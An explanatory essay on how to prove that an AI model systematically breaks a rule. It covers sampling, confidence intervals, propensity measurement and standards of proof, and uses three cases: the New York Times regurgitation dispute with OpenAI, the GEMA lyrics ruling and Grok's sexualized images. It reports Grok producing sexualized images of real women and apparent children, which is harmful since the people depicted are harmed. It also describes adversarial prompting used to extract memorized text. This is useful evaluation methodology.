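# What evidence should establish that an AI model systematically exhibits a prohibited behavior

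## What has to be proved: behavior, disposition and rate

An adverse finding about an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a formal conclusion, by a court, regulator, buyer or evaluator, that the model exhibits a behavior some rule prohibits. The behavior may be copying protected text, producing sexual images of children, slanting political answers, deceiving users or treating people differently by race or sex. A generative model, which composes new text or images in reply to a request (a prompt), may break a rule in one reply and follow it in the next, and a small change in the prompt's wording may reverse the result. An adverse finding therefore nearly always involves an inference from observed outputs to the many more that nobody has seen.

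### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the trained network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and at any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any step. Each chosen token affects the next choice, so an early difference can lead to a refusal in one run and compliance in another.

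Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token, the same prompt often gets different replies, though in theory the reply should repeat exactly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to the way servers process many users' prompts together. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds up its numbers. Rounding then makes the sums come out slightly different, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so can slow the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed an exactly repeatable answer cut the output of the whole batch by 56%, which may be why companies mostly keep repeatable serving for debugging and verification.

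Estimates of how much this matters vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test, repeated at temperature zero, varied by double-digit percentages. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites one in which changing only the serving software shifted scores by up to 16.6 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise mainly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and barely affects those near 0 or 1, and concluded that score differences between models more likely reflect the models than the noise. These results are compatible. Server noise can determine whether a borderline prompt yields a violation on a given run, but it probably won't turn a model that almost never breaks a rule into one that often does.

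Two other sources of variation are more serious for a finding. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that a provider may put a new version of the model behind an unchanged name. The public also usually uses a model as part of a system that includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, tools and an interface. A filter may block output that the model itself would readily produce. An adverse finding therefore has to name the model version, the system around it, the temperature and other settings, and the date. Without these details, the developer cannot check the finding, and nobody can tell whether it still applies after the next update.

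### Ability and disposition

A tester who coaxes a forbidden output from a model once, after hours of trying, has shown that the model can produce it, but not that it tends to. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat both ability and tendency as dispositions, properties defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. Their standard example is fragility. An intact wine glass is fragile because a hard enough blow would break it. They write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behavior v given features of the context, π, and properties of the system, θ. To measure it, a tester holds the system fixed, varies the context and records how the probability changes.

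Capability and propensity differ in which features of the context change the probability of the behavior. A capability varies with the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in a calculation, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification, seems desperate, or hints that someone is monitoring the exchange. A model that lacks the chemistry knowledge to give bomb-making instructions and a model that has the knowledge but declines will have the same record, even though their dispositions differ.

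On this account, neither of the usual kinds of test measures a propensity. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with prompts designed to make it misbehave, explores only a small region of contexts that the testers picked, and Voudouris and colleagues say it yields anecdotes. They compare an average score over a fixed set of questions to testing a cup of tea with eight improvised indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and reporting a temperature of 62.5% because five of them responded. In their procedure, the tester defines the system under test, forms a hypothesis about which features of the context cause the behavior, places those features on a scale before seeing any results, and then varies them systematically with repeated runs. Defining the system comes first because a fragile glass is still fragile inside a padded box, and the tester has to know whether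 the measurement concerns the glass alone or the glass and box together.

This standard is demanding, and Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory yet identifies which cues bring out deception, for example. Some findings do not need to meet it. An inspector can count the violations in last month's conversations without knowing what caused them. The causal account becomes necessary when the finding has to apply beyond the conditions sampled, to next year's users or to requests too dangerous to test. The illustration from Voudouris and colleagues also shows how easily a label can fail to match what is counted. They introduce it as a propensity for honest answers, but the behavior they propose to count is giving disallowed procedural advice.

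The first formal attempt to measure propensities separately from capabilities came from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. (José Hernández-Orallo is a co-author of both papers, so they are not independent lines of work.) One of their examples is a model with a liking for red that must choose the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Each question thus has a band of preference levels, from l to u, within which a model answers correctly. With θ as the model's propensity, the chance of success is

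P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the peak to 1. The curve is a hill, because too much of a tendency and too little can both cause failure, whereas more of a capability only helps. Given enough right and wrong answers, the tester solves for the θ that best explains them.

They applied this to twelve models and four propensities: preferring red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering beyond one's knowledge. The questions were easy, so that failure would reflect inclination rather than inability. They ran each model with no system prompt and then with seven that pushed it in steps from one extreme to the other. The estimated propensities helped predict behavior on other tasks, and a predictor that used both capabilities and propensities beat one that used only capabilities,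 but the gain was small. On questions half of which had no answer in the supplied text, the gain was usually 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On six ordinary benchmarks, it was 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark and statistically indistinguishable from zero when it had.

The more useful result for adverse findings may be how much the system prompt changed the models' measured propensities. For most combinations of model and propensity, the measured level correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. A propensity found under one operator's instructions may therefore be absent under another's. The method is still some way from use in a dispute, because the twelve models are well behind the current frontier and propensities such as a preference for red have no legal significance. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A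 Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the materials to 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism, and note that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities. A second model rated the new questions without seeing the intended bands. It matched both ends of the band on 30.5% of the questions and came within one level, on a seven-level scale, on 83.2%.

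### Three meanings of "systematically"

People who say that a model "systematically" does something may mean that it does so often in ordinary use, reliably under stated conditions, or more often than some comparator. None of these claims implies another.

A hypothetical bank's chat assistant, Teller, must never recommend particular shares, and its true violation rates are known. It recommends shares in 2 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, but in 96 of every 100 where the user claims to be a licensed broker preparing a training exercise. A rival bank's assistant, with the same mix of ordinary customers, does so in 9 of every 10,000 conversations. Teller breaks the rule systematically in the sense that it does so reliably under stated conditions, but in ordinary conversations it does so rarely and less often than its rival. If the rival's rate were 1 in 10,000, Teller would also be worse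 than its rival, though its violations would still be rare.

A journalist could establish the 96% figure in an afternoon by running one prompt a hundred times. Reliability under stated conditions is therefore the easiest of these claims to prove, but also the easiest to overstate, because the tester chose the conditions. It is hard to determine how much behavior under contrived conditions reveals about behavior elsewhere. To show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, an accuser needs a fair sample of that use, and the records are usually stored on the developer's servers. Comparing two models requires using the same prompts, settings and definition of a violation for both.

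### From a count to a rate

The violation rate is the share of outputs, from a defined set of inputs, that break the rule. Suppose a regulator draws 400 prompts at random from one month of an assistant's logs and finds that 12 of the replies violate the rule. The violation rate in the sample is 12/400, or 3%. The month's logs are the sampling frame, the set from which the sample is drawn, and strictly speaking the 3% describes only that set.

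Another random 400 would have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample. One good method, the Wilson interval, includes a candidate rate r whenever the observed rate p lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, that is, whenever

|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

With p = 0.03 and n = 400, every r from about 1.7% to 5.2% passes, and that range is the 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, which computes the standard error from p instead of r, gives 1.3% to 4.7%. It fails when a sample contains no violations, because its interval then contains only zero. For 0 violations in 400, the Wilson interval runs up to about 0.95%, which would still allow some 9,500 violations in a million conversations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations,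 and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chose Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes after comparing methods on synthetic and real evaluation data. Reporting error bars is fairly new to the field. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (November 2024) described them as "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 400 prompts are independent, although near-copies provide less information than their number suggests, and that the replies were labeled correctly. It also doesn't account for bias in the sampling frame, the list from which the prompts were drawn. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, a chapter of the manual that American judges use for scientific evidence, give the example of the *Literary Digest*. In 1936 the magazine used replies from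 2.4 million people to predict that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%. Roosevelt won 62% to 38%. The magazine had taken its names largely from telephone books, club rosters and similar lists that overrepresented the affluent, and collecting more replies would not have corrected that bias. Letting the parties select the evidence creates the same problem. Kaye and Stern cite a pollution case with 3,000 claimants in which a federal appeals court would have accepted 30 test cases drawn at random but rejected 30 that the two sides had picked, 15 each. A folder of screenshots collected by one party is open to the same objection.

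### Four kinds of rule

What an accuser must prove also depends on the form of the prohibition. Some rules, such as a ban on sexual images of children, allow no instances at all. One authentic output proves a breach of such a rule, and the rate is irrelevant to liability, though it may affect the penalty. The dispute is then about whether this version of the system produced the output, and whether anyone altered the output or supplied the forbidden content in the prompt. Compliance is much harder to show than a breach, because even a large sample with no violations does not rule out violations outside it.

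Showing that a model exceeds a rate limit requires a sampling frame (the set of conversations the limit covers), a random sample from it and a count of violations. If 12 of 400 sampled conversations contain violations, the estimated rate is 3%, and the whole confidence interval lies above a 1% limit. The estimate also exceeds a 2% limit, but the interval includes rates below 2%, so a larger sample is needed. A rate limit is incomplete unless it specifies the frame, because the same model may violate the rule in 0.02% of ordinary conversations and 96% of hostile ones.

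Comparative rules forbid a model to do worse than some benchmark, such as a rival product, an earlier version, or the same model's treatment of another group of people (discrimination law has its own tests for this). The accuser must prove that two rates differ, and each rate has its own uncertainty. Suppose a rival shows 6 violations in a separate sample of 400. The first model's rate is twice as high, 3% against 1.5%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to +3.5 percentage points, so chance could account for it. With samples of 4,000 and the same two rates, the interval is about 0.9 to 2.1 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. However, enough data will make even a small difference statistically significant. Kaye and Stern give the example of a company that hires 52% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants.

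Under a duty to take reasonable measures, the evidence must establish the developer's conduct: what it knew or should have known, what tests it ran, and what safeguards were available and at what cost. A high violation rate helps to show that something was missing, but the rate alone neither proves nor rules out a breach, because a careful developer may still have some violations and a careless one may have had few so far by luck.

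### How sure the decision-maker must be

Courts express the required degree of certainty as a standard of proof. The balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence, requires the party with the burden of proof to show that its claim is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, used in criminal trials, is the strictest. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) confirmed that preponderance is the default in American civil cases, including those about employment discrimination. Courts depart from it when a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases where the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual. Most civil suits over a model's behavior would fall under the default. A company or agency that is choosing a supplier can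 set its own threshold.

A 95% confidence level describes the method used to estimate a rate. If many investigators each drew a random sample and computed an interval, the intervals would vary, but about 95% of them would contain the fixed true rate. The standard of proof concerns how probable the accusation is in this case, given all the evidence. A 95% confidence level therefore does not mean a 95% probability that the accused is guilty, which would easily meet the civil standard. Kaye (1987) explained this in *Apples and Oranges*, in reply to a proposal that a party should win only if a whole confidence interval lies above the legal threshold.

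A confidence level can overstate or understate the probability that a model violates a rule. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, of which 50 violate the rule, with a procedure that wrongly flags 5% of compliant models and catches 80% of violating ones. It will flag about 48 compliant models and 40 violating ones. Each flagged result is "significant at the 5% level", but a flagged model is more likely to be compliant than not. The opposite problem arises for the assistant with 12 violations in 400 and a limit of 2%. Its 95% interval includes 2%, so a rule requiring the whole interval to lie above the limit would clear it. But if we start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate exceeds 2% is roughly 94%, far more than a civil court requires. That starting assumption is open to challenge, since a long record of compliant versions would lower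 the figure. A court can debate the assumption openly, whereas the confidence level leaves out prior evidence altogether.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the decision theory that Kaye defends, if a wrongful finding does harm F and a missed violation does harm M, expected harm is lowest when the decision-maker finds against the developer whenever the probability of a violation exceeds F/(F + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, the civil standard. If a wrongful finding is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. If a missed violation is four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%, which may justify an urgent inquiry or a temporary restriction even when the evidence is too weak for a judgment.

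A developer wrongly found in violation can lose contracts and its reputation, its users can lose a sound product, and other developers gain a reason to make their models refuse lawful requests. If a violation goes undetected, every copy of the model keeps repeating it. At a rate of 3%, a million conversations contain 30,000 violations. A small test can easily miss the problem, since a model with a true rate of 3% has about a 22% chance of answering 50 independent prompts without a violation. Kaye and Stern advise courts to treat a null result as inconclusive when a study has so little power to detect a problem, so 50 clean replies are very weak evidence of compliance.

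## The New York Times against OpenAI: hunted examples and a sample of real conversations

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now hears the suit together with about a dozen similar ones. The main legal question is whether training a model on copyrighted text is fair use, an American defense that allows some unlicensed copying, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide that question without a trial, and that he had not ruled by mid-November.

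The case also involves a factual dispute about how readily OpenAI's models repeat articles they were trained on, which both sides call regurgitation. The Times began with examples it had hunted for. The parties then fought for more than a year over a random sample of real users' conversations.

### Exhibit J

The complaint included more than a hundred examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, reproducing or closely summarizing Times articles, most of them in an attachment called Exhibit J. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (The New York Times, 2024) explains that the newspaper's investigators gave the model the first few words or sentences of an article and let it continue. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so if it has memorized an article, a distinctive opening makes the article's next words the most likely continuation.

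OpenAI replied in January 2024 that regurgitation was a "rare bug" (quoted in Metz, 2024, *OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'*). In a court filing the next month, reproduced in part in The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's models*, OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack its products, and that this person had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get "highly anomalous results". It also said that the prompts were deceptive and broke its terms of use, that they contained portions of the articles the Times was trying to extract, and that nearly all of those articles were already on other public websites.

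The Times called the hacking charge false and irrelevant. It said it had to probe the models because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains them on. That answer defends the method but does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI was still asking for that number in March 2026, more than two years after the complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) describes OpenAI's request to Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the pretrial disputes, for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to depose the consultant who worked on it. American procedure normally shields an expert whom a party hires but does not call as a witness. A litigant can therefore have good legal grounds for withholding information that a scientific journal would demand.

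### The arithmetic of selection

OpenAI was accusing the Times of cherry-picking: reporting chosen outputs without saying how many attempts were made or how the examples were selected. The objection has a simple mathematical basis. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose a model copies an article once in 10,000 tries, a probability p of 0.01%. A tester who makes 100 tries has about a 1% chance of seeing a copy, and one who makes 30,000 has about a 95% chance. In general, 3/p tries give roughly a 95% chance of at least one copy, however small p is. A persistent tester can therefore find an example of almost anything a model does at all, and a reader who sees only the example cannot tell whether the model copies in half its runs or in one of every 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to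 security tests that allow an attacker repeated attempts, such as those in the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek.

However, OpenAI's charge proves less than it seems to. At a rate of 0.01%, 30,000 attempts would produce about three copies, but the complaint had more than a hundred examples. If the Times really made 30,000 attempts, about one in 300 succeeded. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the consultant may have spent many attempts finding a form of prompt that then worked nearly every time, and may have found more copies than the Times published. Also, p differs greatly from article to article, so an average over all the attempts may not be close to p for any of them.

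To turn Exhibit J into a measurement, the Times would have had to disclose how it chose the articles, including those that yielded nothing, along with every prompt, how many times it ran each one, the settings, and its rule for stopping. It could also have rerun each successful prompt a hundred times at little expense, which would have shown whether each example was a fluke or a reliable result.

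OpenAI may have held part of this information. The News Plaintiffs (2026) are the Times, the owners of the Daily News and other papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, they say that soon after the complaint OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the interface programmers use to access its models, for the Exhibit J examples. OpenAI's count of the attempts may have come from that search. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI has since destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, nobody can now check the count against them.

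OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the publishers' side cited a study without disclosing that plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it. The plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion on this point in October 2026.

### What a hunted example can prove

One authentic copy refutes the claim that a model never copies. A long copy, such as several paragraphs of a newspaper article, also shows that the model retained the text from training, unless the system fetched it from the web or found it in the prompt. The number of attempts hardly weakens this inference, because no realistic number would produce such a passage by chance from a model that had never seen it. The Times said the purpose of Exhibit J was to find out whether OpenAI had used its articles, and the exhibit is good evidence for that purpose. OpenAI's point that the articles also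 appear on other websites is relevant to where the copies came from, but it doesn't affect whether the model holds them.

Exhibit J is poor evidence of what happens to ordinary users, because few people type the opening sentences of an old article to have a chatbot finish it. How often ordinary users get copies matters to fair use, because a court must consider whether the product competes with the original. OpenAI argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that "rare and isolated" regurgitation cannot harm the market for news. It also concedes that a claim about any particular output would need a separate infringement analysis. A single copy could be enough to support such a claim.

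### Twenty million conversations

Only OpenAI's logs could show how often users received copies. In May 2024, the publishers asked for the conversations related to their content. OpenAI answered that it stores old conversations in compressed form, with little more than the date visible, and could not search billions of them for a phrase. The two sides therefore turned to sampling. According to OpenAI's November objection to the order that followed (OpenAI, 2025), the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before settling for 20 million.

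The random sample covered conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excluded business, education and API customers. The publishers drew the sample from an index that OpenAI supplied. This was a sensible arrangement because it kept OpenAI from picking the conversations and made the publishers choose without seeing their contents.

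According to The Decoder, the Times wanted 120 million logs to show systematic copying and how it had changed over time. OpenAI argued for 20 million, citing the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who said that a sample of that size was statistically valid. OpenAI estimated that preparing 20 million logs would take 12 weeks, compared with 36 weeks for 120 million.

Each side was right about one question, because a sample of 20 million conversations was enough to estimate the overall rate of relevant material, but a sample of 120 million would be much better for detecting monthly changes. The publishers' own expert expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations to contain relevant material. At the lower rate, a sample of 20 million would include about 200 of them, with a 95% interval of about 174 to 230. A sample of 120 million would narrow the margin from about 14% to 6%, which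 would hardly change anyone's view of the overall rate. But 200 conversations spread over two years come to about eight a month, and a monthly count of eight is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 4 to 16. Copying could double from one month to the next and the smaller sample might not show it. In the larger sample, the monthly count would be about 50, and a doubling would be plain.

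### One percentage, two arguments

Both sides used the estimate of 0.001% to 0.006%. The publishers first cited it in July 2025 to support their request for 120 million conversations, since rare events require large samples. When they later demanded the full text of all 20 million conversations, OpenAI argued that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of them could support their claim, and that the other 99.99% were private exchanges about strangers' finances, health and letters to their partners.

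The publishers could reply that even a small percentage of ChatGPT conversations is a large number. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) notes that OpenAI retains tens of billions of consumer conversations. At the estimated rate, ten billion of them would contain 100,000 to 600,000 relevant ones. If each were an infringing copy, the damages could be very large, even though the average user would almost never see one. The total is the natural measure of how much harm the product has done, even though the percentage is the natural measure of what the product is for.

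The estimate also depended on what counted as relevant. In a letter to Judge Wang, OpenAI (2025) complained that the publishers had begun claiming that 14% to 24% of conversations were relevant, citing a study that put that share in a category called "Seeking Information". The category would include a question about how to poach an egg. Using it to define relevance raised the estimated rate more than two-thousandfold.

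OpenAI proposed to hand over only the conversations that a search could link to the publishers' work. According to its updated objection of December 2025, the search would use search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also occur in an article. The parties would study the remaining conversations through classifications and other data that did not reveal their text. This would have protected privacy, but the result would have depended on the search. N-gram matching misses close paraphrases, and the publishers could not have estimated how many copies the search had missed without reading some of the conversations it had rejected.

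In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider. According to OpenAI's objection, she reasoned that conversations that reproduce articles are relevant to the publishers' claims, and that the rest are relevant to OpenAI's defenses. A company that wants to argue that copying is rare needs the conversations without copying, and its opponent must be able to examine them too.

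Judge Stein upheld her rulings on January 5, 2026, agreeing that she had balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that the rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard of review is deferential, so his decision does not mean that a court must always order full production.

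### What the sample contained

OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or about one per 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). Allowing for sampling error, the 95% interval for that count is roughly 16 to 36. OpenAI reports that the longest verbatim passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words, much shorter than the "significant portions" of articles that the Times says its own prompts produced.

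The publishers' experts got similar results. OpenAI's brief gives their rates as 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The brief does not make clear what these are percentages of. The Intercept's figure is one in 50 million, so it cannot be a share of whole conversations in a sample of 20 million. The experts may have counted individual replies, since a conversation can have many. The count of 24 is also far below the 200 to 1,200 that the publishers had expected, but that estimate covered relevant material in general, not just verbatim copying.

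The publishers respond that the sample is damaged. In their sanctions motion, they accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations after the suit began, and of continuing to delete them after Judge Wang ordered it to stop in May 2025. OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations on the agreed list because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. It then delivered the logs with 19 billion redactions, which Wang said made them unusable, and produced a less heavily redacted version in January 2026. Redactions can affect the count because a blacked-out name inside a copied sentence breaks the run of matching words.

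If the roughly 1.7 million missing conversations contained copies at ten times the rate of the others, the total would rise from 24 to about 43, or two in a million, and OpenAI could still call copying very rare. For the total to reach 200, the missing conversations would have needed more than 80 times the rate of the others. Replacing them is therefore unlikely to have hidden frequent verbatim copying, unless the deletions were closely connected to the copying.

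The earlier deletions are harder to dismiss. OpenAI did not keep conversations that users held in temporary mode or chose to erase, and someone using ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might well do either. Because the sample could not include those conversations, it cannot show how they differed from the ones OpenAI kept. The publishers also say that the sample underrepresents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. That would bias the evidence on their separate claim about web browsing but have less effect on a count of text the model had memorized.

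At some point OpenAI added a filter to block regurgitation. A low rate of regurgitation in filtered conversations measures the model and filter together, so it doesn't establish how often the model itself regurgitates or how often users received regurgitated text before the filter existed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before that change.

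The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all. They also want it to find, as a sanction, that the logs include, or would have included if OpenAI had produced them properly, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. A court can make such a finding to keep a party from benefiting from the loss of evidence, but the finding would rest on OpenAI's conduct and would not provide a violation rate. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It used the figure of 24 again in an October brief, which PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes. That brief opposed a motion that concerns only training, so a ruling on the motion may leave the dispute over outputs unresolved.

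Few accusers will obtain a sample of real conversations, because few can compel a company to open its logs. Outsiders may have to count violations in published outputs instead, as researchers did with Grok's sexualized images.

### From hunting to measuring

Both sides also ran experiments on the models, and the results depended heavily on how hard the tester tried to elicit copied text. OpenAI's expert sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles, collected more than 68,000 replies and found no regurgitation. Because about a hundred replies concern each article, the replies are not independent observations. If we count articles instead, finding none in 710 is compatible with a true share of up to about 0.5% of articles. In another test, he used adversarial prompts on 19 articles, one from each outlet, and recovered 2.3% of their content on average.

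Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis tried much harder to extract articles. OpenAI says they used more than 250 million prompts, non-public models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT, and still extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, with an average of under 4.4% of the text of each. OpenAI cites this as proof that the models copy little, but 2.6% of a million articles is 26,000, and the suit concerns millions. The number of prompts also makes a successful extraction weaker evidence of frequent copying, because in 250 million tries an event with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 92% chance of occurring at least once. A report that a tester did or did not extract a passage therefore means little without the probability of extracting it.

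Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed a way to state that probability in 2024. Earlier tests of memorization usually gave a model the start of a passage from its training data and checked whether the likeliest continuation matched the original exactly. A passage that the model would reproduce in one run out of five could fail such a test. Their method, probabilistic extraction, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. If the passage to be reproduced has 50 tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, each calculated with the preceding text in place, then the chance of producing the whole passage in one try is

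q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀,

and the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The passage counts as extractable, for a chosen n and a chosen probability p, if this chance is at least p. The formula is the same one that describes cherry-picking, but the tester now knows the probability of success and has to state the number of tries.

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change how often a model reproduces a passage. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, it will reproduce the passage in about 60% of tries. At 0.9, the rate falls to about 0.5%, and a user would need about 135 tries for an even chance of seeing the passage. At 0.3, which would still be a good guess at ordinary prose, the chance per try is about 7 in 10²⁷. A passage that appears once in a few hundred tries is therefore almost certainly memorized, even though it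 is rare in practice.

In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied the method to books, using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing the continuation for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with 4.4% for an earlier Meta model of similar size. The models had memorized little of most books. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%.

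These results make it hard to defend a general finding that a model "copies books", because the same model has memorized one novel extensively and another hardly at all. Averages over many works, like those in OpenAI's brief, can hide a few that the model reproduces almost freely. The tester doesn't have to hunt for examples with this method, but can calculate q for every passage of a work and report the entire distribution. This requires the token probabilities, which for a closed model usually means getting the developer's cooperation or a court order. The method also measures reliability only when somebody supplies the preceding 50 tokens, so estimating a rate in ordinary use would require checking the logs to see how often users do that.

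### Munich: simple prompts

The Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v OpenAI* on November 11, 2025, without using logs or extraction probabilities. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI's models had reproduced the lyrics in large part in response to simple prompts, such as a request for the lyrics of a named song. The court held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that the models therefore contained copies. It also rejected the argument that the users who typed the prompts were responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

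OpenAI's objection to Exhibit J did not apply to these simple prompts. Nobody had given the models the opening lines, and people ordinarily ask chatbots for song lyrics. The number of attempts also mattered less, because a request that any user might make on a first try does not look like the result of a long search. The legal question was whether OpenAI had copied these nine works, so nobody had to estimate how often users received them. If GEMA had asked for a finding about its whole repertoire, selection would again have been a problem, because GEMA chose the songs, and models are especially likely to memorize famous lyrics, which appear on many websites.

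The same court has since ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case based on six sample compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard research on extracting training data and likened the model to a compressed file such as an MP3, which loses some detail but keeps the song. In Britain, the court that heard Getty Images' suit against Stability AI had taken the opposite view, that a model does not contain copies of its training data.

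## Grok's sexualized images: estimating a rate from published outputs

The chatbot Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on Musk's social network, X. Users could mention @Grok in a thread and ask it to alter a picture, and it would post the result there publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it in enormous numbers to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Most of those pictured were women, and some were children. Because Grok's posts were public, outsiders could count them without a court order, whereas the newspapers had to fight for more than a year to get ChatGPT's logs.

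Sources give different launch dates for Grok's image feature. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, began its count on December 29. *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) gives that date as the launch. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) dates X's "Edit Image" button to December 23 or 24 and notes that @Grok had been able to edit pictures since the spring. The button took users to Grok's website, where the result stayed private unless they shared it, so a count of @Grok's posts may miss much of what the button produced.

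Demand jumped on December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8.

### Two counts

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that @Grok posted between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to help sort them. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's definition of a sexualized image as a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that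 CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images (65%) in the sample, including 101 (0.5%) that probably depicted children. Each image in the sample represented about 231 on X, so CCDH estimated that @Grok had posted 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children.

Conger and colleagues, reporting for The New York Times, analyzed 525,000 images from January 1 to 7. They used one AI model to identify images containing women and another to identify sexual images, and they checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the Grok account's posts, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, were sexualized images of women.

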